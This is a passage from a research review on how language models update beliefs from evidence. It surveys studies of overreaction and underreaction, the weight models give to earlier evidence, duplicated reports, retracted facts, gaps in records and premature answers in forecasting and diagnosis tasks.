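Economists also use language models as stand-ins for people who answer surveys about the economy. In an early study, Bybee (2023) compared a model's forecasts from *Wall Street Journal* news with those of professional forecasters and investors. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison using Google's Gemma 2 for fourteen quantities, including inflation and housing starts. Its correlations can show whether a model and people are optimistic at the same times, but they cannot show whether either updates by the right amount, a limitation they share with Imran and colleagues' coefficient.

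A forecasting game with a known answer avoids this problem. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) adapts one from an experiment with people. A computer generates a series in which a fixed fraction of each deviation from the average carries over to the next period. If that fraction is one half and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast for the next is 5 above. The model sees 40 past values and forecasts the next two, over 40 rounds. At all six levels of persistence tested, when the model revised a forecast upward, the outcome tended to be lower than the forecast, which indicates overreaction. Random variation in the model's answers would also bias the result toward apparent overreaction.

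How much a model reacts also depends on the role it is given. In *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026), a model playing a chief executive gave considerably more weight to economic signals than the same model playing a household. Researchers who use such answers to study how people form expectations are therefore partly measuring the effect of the prompt.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested four agents on forecasts of American economic data before the data were published. All four had trouble with sharp reversals from one month to the next. This failure could come from trusting the latest trend too much or from responding too weakly to signs of change. The agents also failed to beat professional forecasters on inflation, but they had little room to improve on the professional consensus, which missed consumer price inflation by at most 0.1 percentage points in four of five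 months.

### The same model and the same news

Tao and colleagues' replays offer the best clue to why the findings conflict. Since the evidence was fixed, they could vary what Gemini 3.8 Flash remembered from one search to the next and compare its changes with the market's:

| What the model keeps | Average change, in points | Size relative to the market's | Share in the market's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
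| Previous forecast, reasons and notes | 4.5 | 0.76 | 59% |
| Previous forecast and reasons | 4.9 | 0.83 | 59% |
| All evidence so far | 5.9 | 0.91 | 49% |
| Nothing | 8.4 | 1.24 | 50% |

Compared with the market, the model underreacted when it had notes and overreacted when it had no memory. Without memory, the model makes a new forecast from whatever the latest search returned, so its forecast can change because the search found different pages or because its answers vary randomly. This variation, rather than an exaggerated response to news, probably explains the overreaction. Without memory, the model's changes matched the market's direction only half the time, which fits this explanation.

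Notes made the forecasts steadier but only slightly more accurate, and they could preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised rates in September 2026, all four models kept notes that stressed softer inflation, and their estimates of a rate increase drifted down while the market's rose.

### Explaining the conflict

Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched in their views when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it. This fits their own results and those of He and colleagues, but the models in EvolveCast apparently updated too little on new evidence, as did Gemini when it had notes.

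Prior knowledge does not explain the difference either. Akke and colleagues tested this by giving models the full chemical names, then generic labels with chemical properties, and finally no chemistry, with options named after things like birds and cars. The models overreacted in all three versions.

Timing may matter more. In the laboratory tasks, the first batch of data moved beliefs most, and a study of only the later rounds would have found a milder error. But late measurement cannot explain the underreaction in EvolveCast, because every comparison there is between a forecast made without news and one made with it.

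The findings correspond more closely to whether a model could see its previous answer. Gemini updated less when it could, Qwen3-8B gave higher risk estimates when it was shown a higher previous estimate, and Gemma, in Kumaran and colleagues' study, was much less likely to change an answer it could see. In He and colleagues' study, models also read their own earlier arguments as they reasoned. The models in EvolveCast are again the exception, since they underreacted even though they answered each question afresh. They were also the smallest models, and the size of their underreaction is uncertain.

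Some of the conflict comes from measuring models against different standards. Suppose a crowd's forecast goes from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, while a model's goes from 0.50 to 0.58, back to 0.50 and then to 0.58. The model's average change is 8 percentage points and the crowd's is 10, so the model underreacts relative to the crowd. But the model's total movement is 0.019, while its uncertainty falls by only 0.006. If this pattern held over many questions, the same forecasts would count as overreaction under the test used by Akke and colleagues.

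Measurement noise would hide entrenchment, so it cannot explain He and colleagues' results. But it makes changes look larger, and Tao and colleagues do not correct for it in their comparison with the market. Correcting for it would lower Gemini's ratios, so the underreaction with notes would look stronger and the overreaction without memory might disappear.

### Is a human crowd a fair benchmark?

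In Tao and colleagues' test, the market was more accurate than any model, with a final Brier score of 0.176. When a model disagreed with the market, prices tended to move further from the model's forecast. These price changes were therefore informative, which supports using them as a reference.

But traders often have information that a model has not read. On one question about first-week album sales, the searches returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while market prices already implied a 99 percent chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. A low forecast there reflects missing evidence rather than underreaction. In the cases where models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to misreading. That breakdown relies on the judgment of another model, which was given the outcomes.

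A crowd may also have reacted to news before it was published. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that traders had largely anticipated updates to an official temperature forecast. In Chicago, when the forecast changed by one degree, the market moved by about 0.02 degrees in total around the time of publication. Compared with the market, a model that learned of the change from that update would seem to overreact greatly.

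Crowds also make updating errors. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) shows that professional forecasters' consensus on economic output responds too little at first to news about oil supply and eventually overreacts. If the Metaculus forecast is slow because some members have not revised their answers, a model that moves even less is further from the correct update than its gap from Metaculus suggests. But some of a model's apparent sluggishness is justified if the market it is compared with overreacts.

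Part of a model's shortfall may also arise because it weighs the evidence correctly but then understates its conclusion when it gives a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes models that answer 0.60 when the evidence supports 0.85, which is a response ratio of 0.23 when starting from 0.50. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several models gave cautious probabilities even when the prompt included market data showing that traders considered an outcome almost certain.

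Forecasts can also be judged against outcomes, which don't depend on a crowd. Yuan and colleagues reject outcomes because a model that blindly answers 100 percent looks best on any single question where the event happens. Over many questions, however, that model scores worse than one that answers with the true probability. For events with a 60 percent chance, always answering 100 percent gives an average Brier score of 0.40, while answering 60 percent gives 0.24. Researchers could therefore use Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method to check whether a model's revisions predict its errors. Tao and colleagues' replays contain the necessary forecasts and outcomes, but with 144 resolved questions and about four forecasts each, the test would probably detect only large errors.

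## How much earlier evidence weighs against new evidence

In Tao and colleagues' replays, Gemini changed its forecasts less when it could see its earlier ones. Whether it changed them too little depends partly on how much evidence the earlier forecasts rested on, and a probability alone doesn't show this. One head in two tosses of an unknown coin justifies a probability of 0.50 for heads, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss lands heads, the probability should rise to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

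A belief's evidence weight is the number of new observations it is worth. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, this equals the number of observations behind the belief. A model that gives earlier evidence too little weight will overreact to the next fragment, and one that gives it too much will underreact.

### What 64 coin tosses are worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured evidence weight by giving models a set of coin tosses, adding sixteen more, and asking for an estimate. They varied the share of heads among the old and the new tosses and fitted a formula to the answers:

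$$\text{estimate} = c + a \times \text{old share of heads} + S \times \text{new share of heads}$$

$$\text{evidence weight} = 16 \times \frac{a}{S}$$

After 64 old tosses, a Bayesian reader who starts by treating every bias as equally likely has $a = 0.78$ and $S = 0.195$, which gives a weight of 64. If $a$ and $S$ are equal, the 16 new tosses influence the model as much as all 64 old ones, and the weight is 16. A model that pulls all its answers toward 0.5 shrinks $a$ and $S$ by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

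The old tosses came either as a record, which listed every outcome in order, or as a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails. Both justify the same belief. The researchers also asked two questions with the same correct answer: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and how likely heads is on the next toss. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to nine open models that answered without reasoning first:

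| Model (parameters) | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5 (122 billion) | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
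| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every model gave the record too little weight, between 20 and 53. At a weight of 20, sixteen new tosses have 44 percent of the influence on the estimate, when they should have 20 percent. The weights given to summaries ranged from 9 to 151, so some were too low and others too high. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models and 2.1 in the six smaller ones.

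Li and colleagues made a simpler comparison that doesn't need the formula. They selected records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then compared its estimates after the same 16 new tosses. In four of the six smaller models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

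Li and colleagues propose that these models work out an answer from the text each time rather than keeping a tally of the evidence. When a summary says "35 heads and 29 tails," a model can use the proportion and ignore the total. In the three smallest models, raising the total in the summary from 8 to 64 multiplied the summary's weight by only 0.7 to 3.5, when it should have grown eightfold.

If this explanation is right, writing the totals down should help. The researchers tested this on three of the open models by letting them reason before answering. The models counted the old tosses, added the new ones and answered from the sum. The 64 old tosses then counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the models had seen a record or a summary. The models' main difficulty was counting a long record. After a long record, 64 to 79 percent of their answers matched the correct total, compared with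 94 to 99 percent after a summary, and they needed more than twice as many tokens.

The latest commercial models come much closer to the correct weight. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 66, whether the tosses were presented as records or summaries. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave them a weight of 67 to 72 when they were presented as records, but only 39 to 49 when they were presented as summaries.

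### Summarizing early fragments

An assistant that follows a story for weeks may replace its early material with a summary before it reads more. Suppose a model summarizes 64 coin tosses, 40 of them heads, and then sees 16 more, only 4 of them heads. The correct estimate of the probability of heads is about 0.55. If the model gives the summary the weight of 9 tosses, its estimate is 0.39, and if it gives the summary the weight of 151 tosses, its estimate is 0.59. The error can go in either direction, so no constant correction would fix it. Keeping the totals in the summary helps only if the model calculates with them.

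The wording of a summary also affects how much models update. When the prompt told models to assume a certain probability of heads, none of the open models revised it after sixteen new tosses when asked about the next 100 tosses. The three commercial models never revised it under either question. But when the prompt said that a source had reported the probability, the commercial models gave that report only about as much weight as one or two tosses. Both responses can be reasonable, since an instruction may be meant literally and a reader should drop a report that the evidence contradicts. But an assistant that writes "assume 55 percent" in its notes, when it means "55 percent so far," may later fail to revise the estimate.

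When early fragments are unrepresentative, a summary also has to record what kind they were. A summary of an election count, for instance, has to include which ballots officials have counted, so that the model can still compare the result with the forecast for those ballots. Li and colleagues did not test such summaries.

### Several reports from one source

The correct weight of earlier evidence also depends on how much of it is independent. Enke and Zimmermann's experiments showed that people often neglect this. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether models do the same. In each of its 2,976 cases, two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt states how reports from the same source are related, which varies from fully independent errors to exact agreement, so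 the correct answer can be calculated.

The table gives the correct value of three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports, and the value that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them. The last column shows the belief those three reports alone justify, starting from 0.50:

| Correlation between reports | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.86 |
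| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.65 |

Haiku gave three reports that always agree nearly the weight of three independent ones, which is correlation neglect. It also overweighted independent reports, so part of its error was ordinary overreaction. Two open models did worse with reports that always agree. Qwen 2.5 gave them the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 gave them the weight of 5.5. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the prior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly exact answers in all but one or two cases.

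Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had their reasoning modes off, so the comparison can't show whether differences come from ability or from the chance to calculate. Haiku could still write out some steps in its reply. When it was told in a later run to write only the answer, the share of its answers that were practically exact fell from 38 to 8 percent.

Telling the model to count each source once is the correct remedy when a source's reports are copies, but it discards two-thirds of the evidence when they err independently. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and with independent reports their expected Brier score worsened by 0.044, a third of the 0.133 that even a perfect forecaster would get. The same instruction worsened Haiku's score by 0.030 when the reports were independent and improved it by 0.030 when they always agreed.

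News stories rarely come with a stated correlation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that about 19 percent of 200,000 news articles nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. They then showed models invented reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. In one version, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims:

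| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

With the note, three copies should count about as much as one report. Llama and Phi-4 did not adjust for it. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, because it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted for the copying but went too far, rejecting every false claim and nearly every true one. The forced choice between true and false caused some of these rejections. When "unsure" was also an option, Pro chose it for every claim with the note and for 89 percent of claims with a single report.

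Without a note on whether reports are independent, even a perfect reader may be unable to tell how much to update. Suppose two identical reports come from sources that are each right 65 percent of the time. Starting from 0.50, the correct belief is 0.65 if one report copies the other and 0.78 if they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that no rule based only on the content of reports can be correct in both cases, so the reader also has to know how the reports came about.

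### A source that shares the model's mistakes

A source can also share the model's errors. A calculator built on a similar language model might make the same arithmetic mistake, and its agreement would then be weak evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured the probability models assigned to various answers, then suggested one of them. Models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they tended to give that answer on their own.

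Some of that is correct, since an answer that already seemed plausible needs less support. But the models gave their earlier beliefs too little influence. Under Bayes' rule, the earlier log-odds between two answers should carry over in full before the suggestion adds to them. In arithmetic problems, only 20 to 65 percent of the log-odds carried over. At 40 percent, odds of 9 to 1 against a suggestion shrink to 2.4 to 1 before the suggestion is counted as evidence. A careful reader would also discount suggestions from sources known to make that particular mistake.

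Several suggestions in a row moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. That would be appropriate if the suggestions repeated the same evidence, but it would be underreaction if they were independent.

Models sometimes used evidence even after identifying it as bad. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer invalid still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time. Shao and colleagues cite two studies that similarly found models could recognize shared sources and other signs of reliability but didn't use them properly.

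### One record or four

How a system divides text into records can change the text's influence even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words in favor of one answer, either as a single record or as four. Splitting words from one source into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging words from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

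Four records also contain more headers and identifiers. When Liu and colleagues kept those equal, all 16 effects were still in the same direction but ranged from only 0.6 to 13 points, so much of the original difference probably came from the extra headers and identifiers. In a second test, which used invented product reviews, splitting one source's text raised its influence in three models but lowered it in Mistral 7B. The order of the records sometimes mattered more than the grouping.

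The prompts did not say which records shared a source, so the models were not ignoring any stated dependence. Their answers depended on how the records were laid out. Li and colleagues found the same effect with coin tosses, using the probability a model gave the next outcome to measure its beliefs. Sixteen new tosses on a separate line moved Llama 3.1 almost twice as much as they should have, while the same tosses at the end of the old line had no effect. Dividing the 64 old tosses into eight labeled sessions raised their weight in Llama from 11 to 17 but lowered it in Qwen3.8 from 28 to 9. A model that follows an election could therefore reach different conclusions if the same evidence came in ten small updates instead of one large one, and the direction of the difference would depend on the model.

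### When a fragment is withdrawn

When an earlier fragment turns out to be unusable, as when a lab reports that it mixed up two samples, the reader should return to what the remaining evidence justifies. In the chip problem, red, red and blue give a probability of 0.70 for bag A. If someone withdraws one red chip for reasons unrelated to the bag, the probability should fall to 0.50. Counting the withdrawn chip as blue would lower it to 0.30.

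Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found an error of this kind in ten open models. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and every model correctly chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched to that candidate 93 percent of the time. When B had the highest score, B was still correct, but the models kept B only 47 percent of the time.

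The models clearly detected the withdrawal, but often dropped the conclusion along with the evidence. In some of their written reasoning, they excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the others. A short explanation before the answer raised accuracy in these cases from 47 to 75 percent. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by about 9 points on this task and 3 points on average across four tasks. The pattern was similar in two tests of formal logic but not in a task about tracking events over time, where models did slightly worse when the answer should change.

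These tasks have definite answers, so they can't show how far a probability would move after a withdrawal, but they suggest that an assistant needs to keep its evidence separate from its conclusion. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes a notebook for this. The agent lists each fact with its date, marks it as superseded when later evidence overrides it, and notes when several articles come from one press release. The notebook preserves the information a correct update requires, but the model still has to use it, and Llama and Phi-4 had the same information about the wire story in their prompts.

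## Whether models notice what has not yet been reported

Early in an election count or a clinical trial, most of the evidence has not arrived, and a careful reader has to consider what the rest will probably show. A direct test would give a model early results that differ systematically from later ones and compare its beliefs with the correct ones at each stage. No published study appears to have done this with partial vote counts or with evidence that an interested party chose to disclose. It is less clear whether anyone has done it with results from the first sites in a clinical trial or the first companies to report earnings.

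The most closely related studies test parts of this skill, such as drawing the right conclusion from a gap in a record or waiting for more evidence before answering.

### What a gap in the record is worth

Suppose 90 percent of companies with a good quarter report within a month, compared with 60 percent of companies with a bad one. A month has passed and one company has not reported. The chance of this was 10 percent after a good quarter and 40 percent after a bad one. If good and bad quarters were equally likely at first, the probability that the company had a good quarter falls from 0.50 to 0.20. A reader who waits for the company's results before updating stays at 0.50.

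An item's absence from a list works the same way. If the item exists with probability $p$, and the list would include an existing item with probability $c$, then its absence lowers the probability to

$$\frac{(1-c)\,p}{1-c\,p}$$

An item's absence from a complete list lowers its probability from 0.50 to zero. The probability falls to 0.17 if the list covers 80 percent of items, but only to 0.44 if it covers 20 percent. The reader therefore has to know how complete the list is.

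*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. In one example, the model must say whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the titles shown does. The correct answer is "no" if the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search or the complete index of only one track. The main test has 2,500 pairs of such cases, and both cases in a pair have the same question and the same facts.

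Without further guidance, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 (12 billion) answered "no" in 37, 41 and 76 percent of the cases that the record could not settle. With the rule explained and room to reason, the models got both halves of a pair right at least 95 percent of the time when the text made it explicit whether the record was complete. When they had to infer completeness from the kind of source, they got both right only 6 to 15 percent of the time, and nearly all their failures came from taking a partial record for a complete one. Across four prompts, they answered "unknown" for these implicitly partial records 0 to 28 percent of the time.

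The models showed a similar gap on real conference proceedings. With the rule and reasoning, they nearly always noticed when an index covered only one of the two collections. When they saw some of the titles from both collections, they answered "unknown" 67 percent of the time (Qwen), 28 percent (Haiku) and 3 percent (Gemma). Min and colleagues also had the models describe the record's coverage before answering, and all three most often made their first mistake in that description.

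Two fixed answers are a crude measure of belief, because absence from a partial list still lowers the probability. Some of the "unknown" cases are also debatable, because if the keyword search used the phrase in the question, a matching title would probably have been among the top 20. All three models are small or inexpensive. Even so, the contrast between stated and inferred completeness is large, and early results rarely come with a note about what is missing.

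### Tests that no doctor ordered

Hospital records have informative gaps because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, used the laboratory results of 500 patients from their first 48 hours in a coronary care unit. Four sizes of Qwen3 estimated each patient's risk of dying in the hospital. The researchers varied how much the prompt said about missing tests and scored the answers by log-loss, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.69:

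| Prompt | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Missing tests marked "Not measured" | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Also told that gaps may be informative | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Also told that a missing test suggests a stable patient | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Marking the gaps made almost no difference on average. Telling the models to work out what the gaps meant helped the smallest model and hurt the two largest, partly because the larger models tended to raise their risk estimates. Only explaining what a missing test meant helped all four models.

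The improvement may overstate how well the models used the pattern of missing tests. Telling a model that missing tests are a good sign should lower most of its risk estimates, which would help any model that overestimates risk, even if it did not use which tests were missing. The smallest model, which did worse than always answering 50 percent, may well have been overestimating. Shuffling the patterns of missing tests among patients would show how much of the gain depends on them.

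Some models learned from examples to make limited use of marked gaps. When the prompt included 50 other patients and their outcomes, marking the gaps lowered the smallest model's log-loss from 0.84 to 0.60. The benefit shrank as model size increased, and the largest model did slightly worse with the gaps marked.

### Evidence that somebody selected

In the Monty Hall problem, the right answer depends on how the host chose which door to open. Most models have learned the standard puzzle, so *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) disguises it and reverses the answer. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

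If the contestant picked the golden sheep, the host can only reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. So when the host reveals the ordinary sheep, the contestant's door has a 2/3 chance of hiding the golden one, and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the familiar answer, "switch."

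One puzzle is weak evidence, but the models also did worse on disguised versions of other famous problems. Across 16 configurations of recent commercial models, average accuracy was 96 percent on textbook exercises and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 percent on the counterintuitive exercises.

A bet in poker is also evidence that somebody chose to produce. Players bet differently with strong and weak hands, so an opponent's actions give information about their cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, in two-player poker. They compared each belief with two calculated answers, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the answer based on the cards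 alone.

The difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this does not mean that the model ignored the bets. It changed its beliefs by three to six times the correct amount, but the changes had almost no correlation with the strength of the evidence (0.06). It also gave worthless hands a probability of 17 percent when the calculated figure was 66 percent. The calculation that uses the bets assumes a strategy for the opponent, and some of the error could come from the model assuming a different one.

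The way somebody picks examples matters as well. Suppose a program prints the numbers 2, 16 and 4. There are seven powers of 2 up to 100 and fifty even numbers. If the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule, the likelihood ratio in favor of "powers of 2" is

$$\left(\frac{50}{7}\right)^3 \approx 364$$

If a user typed in the three numbers and the program only confirmed that they fit, the ratio is 1, because the program would have confirmed them under either rule.

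People usually favor the narrower rule in such problems. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found little sign of this in five older models, including GPT-4o. But when the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of 2, GPT-4o's judgments closely matched people's. The model apparently had trouble generating the possible rules without help. Because the researchers didn't vary how the examples were picked, the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have recognized when the coincidence meant nothing.

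*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) did vary which posts a model read before making a decision. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters read 50 posts from a single pool of invented posts about remote work, then chose a policy for a company. After a balanced selection or one that favored remote work, it chose a remote-first policy all 50 times. After a selection that favored the office, it chose a hybrid policy 34 times out of 50. Rearranging a balanced set of posts had no reliable effect, so the shift came from which posts it read. A small Gemma 4 model chose the hybrid policy every time.

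In a further test, seven open models read 45 documents with a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint. The warning did not reliably reduce the effect of the selection. This resembles selection neglect, but there is no correct work policy to compare the models' answers with, and a model may be right to give some weight to one-sided arguments. The warning also did not specify which viewpoint might be overrepresented or by how much. The 45 documents had no effect distinguishable from chance on three versions of GPT-5.6 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

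### Diagnosis before the evidence is in

A reader who knows that more evidence is coming can also wait for it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) found that models of the time often did not wait. They took complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Across 15 models, average performance was about 90 percent when the models received the whole instruction at the start and 65 percent when they received it in pieces. The models guessed at missing details, proposed full solutions too soon, and kept relying on those solutions after new information had come in.

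Those models were not told that more information would follow, but the models in a newer test of medical diagnosis were. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations each. After each observation, a model could wait for the next one or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point in each case where the evidence first ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

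The table gives the share of cases in which a model answered before that point, and its accuracy on the cases it answered, with its reasoning mode off and on:

| Model | Early, off | Early, on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
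| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

When they reasoned, the Qwen3 models did little better than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time. This is surprising, since reasoning brought models close to the exact answers in Filbry and colleagues' protein problems. The protein problems required models to calculate a belief, while this task also required them to decide whether to stop. Perhaps a model that has just written an argument for a diagnosis is more likely to submit it, but the experiment does not test this.

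With reasoning off, larger and newer models answered early less often, but they often kept waiting after they had enough evidence, and some never answered.

Most of the models could recognize the illness once the evidence was sufficient, giving the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86 at that point. That average could overstate their ability because it includes only cases the model had not yet answered. A second experiment is more convincing because it covers the cases that models had answered too early. When the researchers held back answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

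Feng and colleagues also shuffled the observations that came before the point of sufficiency, which changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases. Some of these changes are expected, because a model that stops early has seen different evidence in each order. But outcomes also often differed when the model saw all the shuffled evidence before stopping in both orders, even though its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were then almost the same.

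### A wrong belief or an early answer

A model commits early when it takes a final action or gives a final answer before it has enough evidence, whatever belief it states. Distinguishing this from a wrong belief requires knowing the penalty for a mistake. *TCM-DiagCommit* (Hou and Hu, 2026), a test based on records from traditional Chinese medicine, deducts 5 points for a wrong diagnosis and 1 point for deferring the decision. Submitting a diagnosis with probability $p$ of being right loses $5(1-p)$ points on average, which is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.80. A model therefore commits too early if it submits a diagnosis that it believes has a 55 percent chance of being right. If it wrongly believes the chance is 95 percent, submitting is sensible given that belief, and the error is in the belief itself.

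In the version with 20 similar diagnoses, five models from 2026 committed to a diagnosis in 84 to 97 percent of cases and ended with a wrong one in 62 to 74 percent. Their average penalty was 3.6 to 4.1 points, compared with 1 point for deferring every case at the start. Even with the full record, the models were right only about a quarter to a third of the time, so waiting alone would not have solved the problem. They needed to detect that they could not tell these diagnoses apart.

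In Feng and colleagues' test, reasoning made the models' beliefs worse as well as their timing. In six of the seven models, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 74 to 90 percentage points when they answered. These models were nearly certain of diagnoses that were mostly wrong, so a tendency to answer before they were confident cannot fully explain their early answers.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports that models committed to a forecast more often when given market data, even though their beliefs barely changed. The study asked twelve frontier models whether an asset's price would be higher after ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. They could give a probability, search for more information or decline because nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5 percent of the time when they had only the question and 54 percent of the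 time when they also had a full panel of market indicators.

The appearance of the extra data mattered more than its content. In a related experiment, models answered 24.5 percent of the time without a panel, 37.6 percent with a real one and 36.8 percent with one containing only invented figures. Of the twelve models, three were strongly affected, two reacted weakly, four never answered and three answered with or without the panel.

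Answering such a question is a mild error if the answer is close to 50 percent. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50, the rate with the full panel fell from 54 percent to 7.5 percent, so most of the answers were close to "I don't know." When the models first had to classify whether a question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90 percent of the time and then answered only 0.4 percent of those questions.

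After training on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, a 3-billion-parameter model no longer answered any of the original questions. The improvement disappeared when the required format did not let the model reason before answering. In one run of a variant of the training, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions.

When checking facts, models also sometimes recognize a problem but don't act on it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four models 150 claims that a data set labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting," and the prompt explained when to do so, but they still called 21 to 48 percent of the claims supported or refuted. Asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. They also gave one-sided verdicts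 about as often when the data set labeled the evidence insufficient. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

*Polistemics* (2026) found that, on questions about political parties' positions, Qwen and Claude almost always said so when the supplied evidence was missing, but then answered from memory. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Nemotron gave a definite answer in 99 percent of responses when it had only partial evidence. An assistant that writes "only some counties have reported" may therefore still project a winner as if they all had, so a test has to check the forecast as well as the caveat.

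### An illustrative test

A direct test could use invented elections. In each race, half the voters vote in person and half by mail. The model receives past results, which imply that candidate A should get 56 percent of the in-person vote and 44 percent of the mail vote, for a total of 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, if A does better or worse than expected, the difference is the same size in both groups.

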